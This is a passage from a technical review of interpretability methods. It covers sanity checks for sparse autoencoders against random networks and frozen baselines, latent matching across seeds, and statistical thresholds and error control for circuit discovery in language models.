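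### Scoring latents with a language model

An SAE has too many latents to check by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write an explanation of each latent and then score the explanation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) calls this the most popular approach but considers it problematic because the score also depends on how the explanations are generated.

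Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a version called fuzzing in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads passages that activate a latent and writes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to judge which of several more passages have the right tokens highlighted. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives about 0.5.

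A latent can score well without representing anything learned. If it activates only on the word "Stark", then "the word Stark" is an excellent explanation, but any network that gives each word its own vector, trained or not, could support such a latent.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions. For the first, they redrew all the weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. For the second, they kept the trained embeddings and redrew the rest. The third was the model at step 0, before training. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector each time a token appeared, so a repeated token never had the same vector twice.

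For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. A second test, based only on whether a passage contains an activating token, gave similar results. The comparison used 100 latents per SAE and curves by layer rather than one average for each model. Still, a fuzzing-score threshold that accepted most latents from the trained model would also accept many from the random ones.

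The score also changed little with the quality of the SAE. In Pythia-1b, the standard SAE had 64 latents per dimension, with 32 active on each token. An SAE with two latents per dimension and four active on each token reconstructed the activations much worse, but the explanations of its latents scored about as well.

Random weights can preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, where z has only a few nonzero entries, such as one for each word present. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few coefficients still describe the vector, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks can make data look sparser, even when the input is Gaussian noise. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

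Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that found clearer differences between trained and random models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found that automatic explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be rare in the way most words are. Another likely reason is that a fork depends on the positions of several pieces, which no single move reveals, so a random network's activations contain little information about it.

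### What token entropy adds

Heap and colleagues expected the trained models to have more abstract latents, so they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t.

The researchers computed each latent's entropy from its strongest examples. A latent active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

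In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way, because most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. One published latent from layer 20 of a random model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model labeled it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, so a latent can get an abstract label without being abstract.

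The control had high entropy throughout, but its latents were active on many unrelated tokens and their explanations scored poorly, so high entropy alone isn't evidence of abstraction. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and good explanations. Thresholds on both entropy and explanation score would separate the models better than a threshold on either one, but they would also exclude any single-word latents that the trained model uses.

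### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the SAE. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay random, and only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, can learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
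- **Frozen encoder:** the inputs to which each latent responds stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder directions can learn.

The baselines score 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. The interpretability score is how accurately GPT-4o-mini can use a latent's description to predict whether the latent is active in a passage. Probing measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept, such as a text's topic. Causal editing tests whether changing latents for "Paris" can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about it, such as the language people speak there.

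No single baseline achieved all these scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder. These are the averages over three seeds for SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 latents active per token:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
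| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

(Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.)

The probing scores for one latent are close partly because each score uses the best of 73,728 latents for that concept. With that many latents, even random ones, at least one will often match a topic fairly well. The full SAE has a clearer advantage with five latents, scoring 0.849 against 0.723 for the soft-frozen decoder. Guessing would score 0.50, so the soft-frozen decoder's improvement over chance is about 64% of the full SAE's.

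The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely better than that. At layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.52. In Llama 3 8B, a frozen-decoder SAE that reproduced none of the activations' variation still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the full SAE of the same type. The layer 19 and Llama results therefore provide little evidence that random and learned SAEs are equally good at editing. The soft-frozen result at layer 12 is stronger evidence, because both the soft-frozen and full SAEs scored far above 0.5.

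Korznikov and colleagues also tested the differences for statistical significance. The full SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had only three seeds, so the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't show that the scores were equal.

### How much the frozen SAEs still learn

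None of these baselines is fully random. In the frozen-decoder SAE, the encoder still has about 170 million trainable weights, which determine when each latent is active. The interpretability score depends on those activations and not on the decoder directions, so a good score is less surprising than it would be if the whole SAE were frozen. The version in the table also drew its random directions to match the covariance of the model's activations, so it had some information about the model before training.

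The frozen encoder is a harder test, because each latent responds to the text along a random direction. About 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5. This could happen because similar passages have similar activations, so the passages with the largest activations along a random direction often have something in common.

The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its cosine limit of 0.8 suggests. A decoder direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A cosine of 0.6 is almost 29 times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn to point partly towards an arbitrary feature, even though Korznikov and colleagues prove that it has practically no chance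 of matching one exactly.

They also tried stricter limits:

| Minimum cosine with starting point | Possible cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

Tightening the limit hurt reconstruction more than it hurt probing or editing. Even with the limit at 0.95, the latents could learn a component 15 standard deviations larger than chance would produce. The results show that an SAE can do well on these tests without its directions closely matching the model's features, but they don't show that learning is unnecessary. Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general.

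### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with known features, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. They scored each feature's recovery by its cosine similarity to the nearest latent.

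When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE types had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, for example, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK allows exactly k active latents on every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average across a batch. The researchers attribute TopK's success to this stricter limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's result also shows that the features were recoverable, so the difficulty of the data doesn't explain why the other three types failed.

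In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. All four types had an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common.

Part of this gap comes from how the data were made. The most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of all feature activations, so an SAE that recovered only those could reproduce much of the data. This explanation doesn't apply to the first experiment, where all features were equally common.

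The recovery rate depends on the threshold, but chance matches are not a problem at 0.8. With 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions, a threshold of 0.3 would count about 97% of the features as recovered, and 0.4 would count about 5%. At 0.5, we would expect less than one recovered feature. However, a threshold of 0.8 treats a latent with a cosine of 0.79 the same as one that does not match at all.

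Averaging the best cosines avoids this problem. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK averaged 0.64 with 20 active latents and 0.83 with 100, while the other types averaged between 0.31 and 0.50. A feature at TopK's average would therefore pass a threshold of 0.8 with 100 active latents but fail with 20. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real language models, where its frozen versions remained competitive with the full SAE.

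### Matching latents across seeds

When the true features are unknown, researchers can check whether a second SAE, trained from a different random seed, learns the same latents. They pair latents whose directions have a high cosine similarity, commonly above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160m. Even across nine seeds, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one SAE. Agreement was lower in larger SAEs and improved with longer training.

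Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs recover the most common features first, so the common latents should recur even if the rare ones don't. They studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. When they compared two SAEs for Google's Gemini embedding model that differed only in seed, 91.8% of latents matched at a size of 512 latents, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had matches in each of five larger SAEs. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of latents matched, compared with a baseline of at most 15% for principal components, the directions in which the data vary most.

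These studies are compatible, since both found less agreement in larger SAEs. But the threshold still has a large effect on how much agreement there appears to be. When Peng and colleagues matched latents between two different embedding models by the correlation of their activations, about 11,000 of 131,072 latents (8%) matched at a threshold of 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) matched at 0.5. Lowering the threshold can also reduce the number of matches if a pair counts only when neither latent has another possible partner, because a lower threshold can give latents more possible partners.

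The matching method's own settings can also change the result. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses optimal transport, which can split a latent's match among several partners. A parameter, ε, controls how widely the match is spread. When the study compared an SAE with itself, each latent should have matched only itself. Essentially all the matching weight fell on the correct latent at ε = 0.03, but only 21% did at ε = 0.60.

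Finding the same feature in SAEs trained with different seeds doesn't show that the language model learned it. SAEs trained on the same network with random weights could all find a latent for "Stark", because the word is in the text whatever the seed. Agreement between seeds can rule out an accident of SAE training, but not structure that comes from the data.

### Whether matched latents do the same thing

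Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, went beyond directions and tested matched latents by ablation. The November study used two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three combinations of model, layer and SAE size. Li trained five SAEs for each and paired every sampled latent with its match in each of the other four. To compare a pair, Li ablated the two latents separately and calculated

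ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²,

where δ is the change in the model's output from ablating the first latent, δ′ is the change from ablating its match, and the sums run over images. (This ε is unrelated to the one in optimal transport.) A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25, which means that the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first.

Each setting had 2,560 pairs:

| Setting | Both cosines above 0.7 | Passed the output test | Share of the 0.7 pairs that failed |
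|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 304 | 41% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 21% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 2,016 | 1,790 | 11% |

One cosine compares the two latents' decoder directions, and the other compares their encoder directions. Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but a threshold of 0.7 also accepted many pairs with different effects. Most seed comparisons use only the decoder cosine, which would accept at least as many pairs at the same threshold.

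The threshold of 0.25 on ε is a choice. In the first setting, 7.5% of pairs passed at 0.1, 12% at 0.25 and 16% at 0.5. In the last setting, 61%, 70% and 75% passed at the same thresholds. The order of the settings stayed the same, and whether "most" or "few" latents recur would depend much more on the model and layer than on this threshold.

When Li matched latents with SAEs whose decoder directions were frozen at random values, none of the 3,200 pairs passed the output test in any setting. Li also kept the trained SAEs but gave each latent another latent's match, and none of those 4,608 pairs passed. The output test therefore separates learned from random directions, which the scores of Korznikov and colleagues often failed to do, though the two studies used different models. The distinction is also easier to make in Li's comparison, which measures whether one random latent reproduces one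 particular learned latent, not whether a random SAE is useful as a whole.

Running the output test on every pair is slow, so Li tried to predict the result from the cosines. Li's rule, fitted on a separate setting, requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. It misclassified 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs, mostly by rejecting pairs that passed the output test. In the first setting, it rejected 53 of the 304 passing pairs and accepted four that failed. A well-chosen cosine threshold can therefore work, but the decoder threshold here is much higher than 0.7.

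A third measure, which Li added after seeing the main results, helps explain why. It compares what the two latents add to the activations at the ablated layer:

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the latents' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. If two latents have a decoder cosine of 0.7, the error can't fall below 0.51 even if they are active on exactly the same tokens. Two latents with identical directions and equal activation sizes still have an error of 0.4 if ρ is only 0.8. With the same threshold of 0.25, this measure mispredicted 23 to 34 pairs per setting, fewer than the cosine rule. It can't replace the output test entirely, because later layers may treat a small difference as important. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, and that disagreement persisted on new images.

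### What this means for relations between latents

A relation between two latents can recur in another SAE only if both latents do, so a dependency found in one SAE may be missing from another. If 54.5% of latents have a match in another SAE and the matches are independent, both latents will have a match in only about 30% of pairs. The true share could be higher, because related latents are often common ones, which recur more.

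Relations can also come from the text alone. Suppose an SAE for a random network has one latent for "Los" and another for "Angeles". If 95% of the documents that contain "Angeles" also contain "Los", a co-occurrence graph with a conditional-probability threshold of 0.75 would make "Los" the parent, although the network has learned nothing. Opposite latents can arise from random geometry, even without patterns in the text. An SAE with frozen, uniformly random directions would contain all the opposites expected by chance, yet Korznikov and colleagues found that such an SAE scored 0.67 on one-latent probing.

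Peng and colleagues show how large these graphs can become. In an SAE with 131,072 latents for the Gemini embedding model, they declared 114,762 parent-child pairs. A parent had to be active on at least 70% of the texts that activated the child, allowing for sampling error. It also had to be active at least five times as often on those texts as in the whole collection. The second rule removes parents that pass the first only because they are common, since a latent active on more than 20% of all texts can't meet it. It doesn't remove relations that come from repeated text. For example, their hierarchy for food includes a latent whose examples all repeat the standard notice that "Percent Daily Values are based on a 2,000 calorie diet".

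No published work appears to have counted dependencies, opposites or co-occurrences between the latents of SAEs trained on random networks. Heap and colleagues trained such SAEs but scored their latents one at a time. Korznikov and colleagues also compared scores rather than relations between latents. Jiang and colleagues used 100 random pairs as a baseline, but those pairs came from an SAE for a trained model. It is therefore not yet known how many of the 114,762 parent-child pairs a random network would also produce.

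## Setting thresholds that limit false findings

Counting the parent-child pairs that a pipeline finds in a random network would also help set its threshold. If a pair of latents or an edge can reach a certain score in a random network, which has learned nothing, only higher scores are evidence of learning.

### From a null distribution to a threshold

A null distribution is the distribution of scores a pipeline gives when the claimed mechanism is absent. Researchers can estimate it by running the pipeline on randomised networks or shuffled data. A threshold at the 95th percentile of this distribution lets through 5% of the edges that have no effect. That error rate may be acceptable when testing a single edge, but if no edge in GPT-2 small had an effect, the threshold would still let through about 1,625 of them.

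To limit the chance of even one false edge, researchers can record only the highest score from each null run. If they make 19 null runs and set the threshold at the highest score in any of them, the chance that at least one edge would pass is 1 in 20 when the real network is no different from the null ones. This method needs far fewer random networks than the roughly 650,000 required to test each edge separately.

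The 5% figure applies when no edge matters. If some edges matter, the threshold still limits false findings among the rest, provided their scores are distributed as they were in the null runs. A single threshold suits edges with similar amounts of noise. If the null scores of edge A have a standard deviation of 0.001 and those of edge B 0.010, a threshold of 0.030 is three standard deviations for B but 30 for A. Dividing each edge's score by the standard deviation of its null scores before setting the threshold avoids this mismatch.

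### Ten p-values and three answers

A p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the observed one if the edge has no effect. Suppose ten edges have the p-values below, and the researcher wants to work at the 5% level:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Kept by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | All three rules |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | All three rules |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Uncorrected, Benjamini-Hochberg |
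| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Uncorrected, Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Uncorrected, Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | Uncorrected |
| 7–10 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.035–0.050 | None |

An uncorrected test keeps the six edges with p-values below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.005 and keeps two edges. It limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of declaring at least one false finding, to 5%.

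The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared findings that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with a limit of k × 0.05/10. It then finds the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit and keeps the k smallest p-values, which here means five edges. If the second p-value were 0.011, the procedure would keep that edge even though its limit is 0.01, because the fifth p-value is still within its own limit.

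With many edges, the two corrections differ much more. For GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0000015. If 300 edges pass Benjamini-Hochberg, the threshold for the last of them is 300 times higher, at 0.00046, and we would expect up to 15 of the 300 to be false. That many false edges is tolerable in a diagram that someone will check, but not in an argument that fails if any one edge is wrong.

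### Dependence between edge scores

Edge scores are not independent. In EAP, all the edges leaving a head share one factor, the change in that head's output. If a sample of prompts exaggerates that change, it distorts the scores of all those edges together, raising some and lowering others depending on the gradients.

Bonferroni's guarantee holds however the tests depend on one another, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. But the correction can be stricter than necessary. If the ten tests were copies of one another, the chance of a false finding would be 0.5% instead of the permitted 5%. The highest-score threshold reduces this excess strictness because each null run includes the same dependence between tests.

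Benjamini-Hochberg's guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, but edge scores that can move in opposite directions may not meet either condition. Under arbitrary dependence, the guaranteed limit on the false discovery rate grows by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K for K tests. This factor is 2.9 for ten tests and 11.0 for GPT-2 small's edges, where a nominal 5% limit becomes 55%. Only a contrived pattern of dependence would produce an error rate that high. Dividing every p-value cutoff by the same factor restores the 5% guarantee, but in the ten-edge example this keeps only one edge, fewer than Bonferroni does.

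Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over repeated studies. A rate of 5% could mean that 5% of the reported edges are false in every study, or that all of them are false in one study in 20 and none are false in the rest. Strong dependence makes errors more likely to be concentrated in a few studies.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that remains valid however the tests depend on one another. It replaces p-values with e-values, which can't be negative and average at most 1 when there is no effect, so a large e-value is evidence of an effect. One way to convert a p-value is E = κp^(κ−1), with κ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. The procedure keeps the findings with the k largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the kth largest e-value is at least K/(0.05k).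 Here K is the number of tests and 0.05 is the target false discovery rate.

The basic version of this procedure, applied to the ten p-values, keeps no edges if κ is 0.5 and one if κ is 0.1. Madras and colleagues used a more powerful version to check claims about patterns in models' behaviour rather than claims about circuits. Existing search methods had false discovery rates of 40% to 95% without the procedure. Using it with a target of 10% lowered those rates to about 10%, but the methods also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. Part of that loss probably came from using half the queries for testing instead of searching.

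Their split between searching and testing would also help with circuits. In ACDC, whether an edge seems to matter depends on which edges the search has already deleted, so the hypotheses change as the search runs. Researchers can avoid this by finding a circuit on one set of prompts, fixing the list of edges, and testing those edges on another.

### Formal tests of whole circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed what appear to be the first formal hypothesis tests for circuits. They applied them to the two compiled Tracr networks and to four published circuits from trained models: the indirect object and year-comparison circuits in GPT-2 small, the Docstring circuit, and a circuit for induction, the task of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

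| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass, the circuit must | Published circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40–60% of prompts | Not reject it | None |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the remaining scores are unrelated to the full model's | Not reject it | Induction |
| Minimality | Each edge matters more than 90% of irrelevant edges | Not reject it for any edge | Induction, possibly Docstring |
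| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | Reject it | All four |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating at most 90% of random circuits | Reject it | All four or three, depending on the random circuits |

Both compiled circuits passed the first three tests. The main text counts Docstring as passing minimality, but an appendix says only the induction and compiled circuits passed.

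In the first three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the ideal property, so a circuit can pass because there was too little data to show a flaw. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real flaws. The induction data had only 40 text sequences, which may have made passing easier. Conmy and colleagues supplied those sequences and also found the circuit with ACDC, using the same kind of ablation as the tests. If the search used the same sequences, the test was biased towards passing this circuit.

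The equivalence test ignores the size of a difference. If the model scores 3.50 on every prompt, a circuit that always scores 3.49 fails because it never outscores the model, while a circuit that scores 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half passes. The four published circuits outscored their models on 3% to 24% of prompts, so they did worse than the full model on most prompts, but the test doesn't show by how much.

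### Random circuits and random edges as controls

For the sufficiency test, Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by adding random paths between the model's input and output until the circuit reached a chosen size. They drew 100 such circuits for each comparison. At the 5% level, the published circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100 to support the claim that it beats more than 90% of all random circuits.

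The indirect object and year-comparison circuits beat random circuits that had 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and Docstring circuits beat random circuits that had 30%. This comparison may be less demanding than it sounds, because even a large random circuit can easily miss something important. If a random circuit included each edge independently with a 90% chance, it would contain all of a 37-edge circuit about 2% of the time and practically never contain all of a 1,041-edge circuit. The comparison may therefore favour large published circuits.

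The minimality test needs edges known to be irrelevant. Shi and colleagues added a random path to each published circuit, removed one of the new edges and measured the change in performance. They repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times to get a null distribution against which to compare the circuit's own edges. The method assumes that random paths don't matter. If a published circuit left out a real backup path, some added edges could restore it, and genuine edges would then look unimportant by comparison.

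Shi and colleagues present this test as a principled way to choose ACDC's threshold τ. It expresses the threshold in a more meaningful unit, but the 90% is still a choice. With 10,000 random edges and a Bonferroni correction for a circuit of about 1,000 edges, the test calls an edge unnecessary unless it matters more than about 89% of the random ones. Changing the significance level from 5% to 1% would move that figure by only about 0.1 percentage points, whereas lowering the 90% to 50% could stop the test from calling many edges unnecessary. The correction limits false claims that an edge is unnecessary, but it doesn't limit the number of spurious edges that stay in the circuit.

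Removing about half the edges from the year-comparison circuit, or 20% from the indirect object circuit, left faithfulness roughly unchanged. Both circuits had easily beaten the random circuits, so a circuit can pass this comparison even if many of its edges do nothing.

In the partial necessity test, ablating each of the four circuits did more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from the edges outside it. Docstring failed when the random circuits were drawn from the whole model. For the indirect object and year-comparison tasks, ablating the published circuit with values from altered prompts did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen when the ablation used zeros, so the result depended on the ablation method as well as the circuit.

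Random circuits also appear as a simpler control, without a formal test. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a system to prune GPT-2 small's edges and applied it to seven new tasks. Replacing each circuit with a random one of the same size gave a score of 0.00 on all seven. This is good evidence that it matters which edges the circuits contain, but not that every edge is needed. For a task about choosing "he" or "she", the circuit that went through this check had 628 edges and a faithfulness of 0.997. After some further training, the system found one with 390 edges and a faithfulness of 0.995. (Mahale's random circuits of matched size served another purpose, to show how often descriptions would differ if the edges were random.)

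### One global threshold

According to its abstract, *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (CVPR 2026) combines one threshold for all edges with a second, based on a null hypothesis, that controls the family-wise error rate. The abstract also mentions adjusting the scores for their variance. A single threshold needs this adjustment if some edges have noisier scores than others. The abstract reports no measured error rate.

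Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, gives the published method's steps under the same title:

1. Estimate how much the loss would rise without each edge, using integrated gradients.
2. Choose how much of the model's behaviour to retain, such as 95%.
3. Sort the edges by absolute score and search for the highest threshold τ whose circuit retains that much.
4. Add some of the edges just below τ, so that noise near the threshold does less harm.
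5. Restore edges if the circuit no longer connects the input to the output.

The search repeatedly halves the range of possible thresholds, so it takes only about 15 tests for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. It may miss the smallest circuit that meets the target if adding edges can make performance worse. In the method's own results on the indirect object task, the circuit's loss exceeded the full model's by 2.72 with 75 edges and 0.76 with 750, but by 1.14 with 1,500.

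The 750-edge circuit had a lower excess loss than one from EAP-IG, which had an excess loss of 1.01. Removing the 750-edge circuit from the model also did slightly more damage, raising the loss by 8.43, compared with 8.33 for the EAP-IG circuit. On the MIB benchmark, the method was best or nearly best for most combinations of task and model, though it did less well on multiple-choice questions.

Changing the retention target from 90% to 99% moved the benchmark's CPR score by only 0.012. This is weak evidence that the circuit is stable, because CPR is an average over circuits of many sizes and doesn't measure whether a particular circuit kept the same edges.

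The Papernotes summary describes no steps or results that involve a null hypothesis or an error rate. A retention target sets a minimum faithfulness score, as the 85% rule does, and does not limit false edges. The abstract is therefore the only source for the claim of family-wise error control. Researchers could test this claim by running the method on networks with no relevant mechanism and counting how often it returns any edge.

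### Intervals that allow repeated looks

Researchers often check results while an experiment is running and stop once the results look convincing, but ordinary significance tests don't account for this. A nominal 5% test gives a false positive about 19% of the time if the researcher checks at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a method (CIF) that allows any number of looks:

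1. State which prompts and interventions the claim covers, and define a score between 0 and 1 for each run.
2. Draw a prompt and an intervention at random, run the model and record the score.
3. Update an interval for the average score.
4. Stop when the whole interval is above a stated minimum, or when the budget runs out.

The intervals form a confidence sequence, meaning there is at least a 95% chance that all of them, from the first run to the last, contain the true average. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes. After 2,000 runs, its interval is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 for the same kind of interval if the researcher checks the results only once.

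A second version works like a bet. For each possible average m, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether the scores will be above or below m. Each score Y multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(Y − m), where λ is the size of the bet, at most 0.5 in either direction. If m is the true average, the bets are fair and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so CIF rules out m when the money reaches $20. For example, if m were 0.90, every score were 0.97 and the bet were 0.5, the money would grow by 3.5% per run and pass $20 after 88 runs.

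Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Copying the circuit's activations from a normal run into an altered one recovered an average of 96% to 97% of the lost performance. With betting intervals, certifying at least 90% recovery took 102 to 118 runs per circuit. Certifying 95% took 357 runs for the 13-head circuit and 1,545 for the 7-head one. With the simpler intervals, certifying even 90% for the 13-head circuit took 1,875 runs.

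All five circuits passed at 95%, so the interval, though valid, can't help a researcher choose between them. One of the five has just three heads, which copy the name to the output. Restoring those heads' activations also restores whatever earlier components computed, so the result shows that the answer passes through them but not how the model computed it.

Whether a simplified version of a network passes a threshold also depends on the interventions used to test it. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee swapped hidden activations between images and compared simplified versions of the network with the original. When each activation had a 10% chance of being swapped, one simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time and passed a 90% minimum after 64 runs. When the chance was 50%, the same version agreed only 69% of the time, and no simplified version passed.

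CIF also lets a researcher sample more often from interventions that seem likely to fail. Each result is weighted by the intervention's intended probability divided by the probability actually used. If an intervention should make up 1% of cases but the researcher samples it 10% of the time, its weight is 0.1. This weighting keeps the target the same, provided the researcher chooses the sampling probabilities before seeing the next score. In the main comparison, sampling guided by past failures took longer than ordinary random sampling, with a median of 3,800 runs rather than 1,217 to certify agreement of at least 90%. It also took longer to show that agreement was below 70%, with a median of 118 runs rather than 88, although there were only five trials of each method.

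In 500 simulations that checked the results after every ten runs, the 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time. The 95% guarantee covers one claim chosen in advance. Someone who scans K edges and reports the best one can apply a Bonferroni correction by requiring the money to reach 20 × K dollars instead of $20. For GPT-2 small's edges, that takes about 4.5 times as many runs per edge if the money grows at the same rate.

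### Minimum effect sizes for edges

None of these corrections removes edges whose effects are real but trivial. Suppose an edge changes the output by 0.0001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across prompts. The average effect is 0.2 standard errors from zero with 100 prompts, 2 with 10,000 and 20 with a million, so with enough prompts the edge would pass any correction.

Researchers can instead test whether the effect exceeds a minimum that they consider important. The table shows the smallest observed average that would pass a one-sided Bonferroni test for 32,491 edges, if the standard deviation is 0.005 and the averages follow a bell curve:

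| Prompts | Testing for an effect above zero | Testing for an effect above 0.0100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0023 | 0.0123 |
| 400 | 0.0012 | 0.0112 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0100 |

In the middle column, the threshold keeps falling as the data grow, so the circuit keeps gaining trivial edges. In the last column, the threshold settles at the stated minimum. Gao and Sun's LENS also uses a stated minimum for interactions, and Asiaee uses one for the recovery of a whole circuit.

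Corrections for multiple testing don't determine the minimum, so someone still has to choose it, but it can be expressed in terms that readers can judge. For example, GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the indirect object task is 3.56, so a minimum of 1% of that would be about 0.036.

A minimum for single edges can also exclude edges that matter only in combination, such as both edges in the A-or-B network. Testing groups of edges would catch such cases, but there are many more groups than edges, so it would require correcting for many more tests.

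### Guarantees against the wrong null

An error guarantee applies only to the null hypothesis that the researcher tested. The "cryptographic keys" latent survived a correction for chance differences between failed and successful prompts, but that correction did not guard against a real difference caused by the word "keys". Testing whether the latent only tracks that word would have addressed the claim about encryption.

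Similarly, outperforming random circuits rules out a chance selection of edges as the explanation for a circuit's performance, but only a comparison with randomised networks tests whether the behaviour requires training. Asiaee makes a related point about CIF, which can measure a score reliably but can't show that the score captures the mechanism.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as an independent case. Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 prompts from ten templates, and an edge's effect has a standard deviation of 0.005 between templates but hardly varies within a template. Treating the prompts as independent gives a standard error of 0.00016. But a claim about new templates has only ten independent cases behind it, so the standard error is 0.0016, ten times as large.

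## How to report the robustness of a finding

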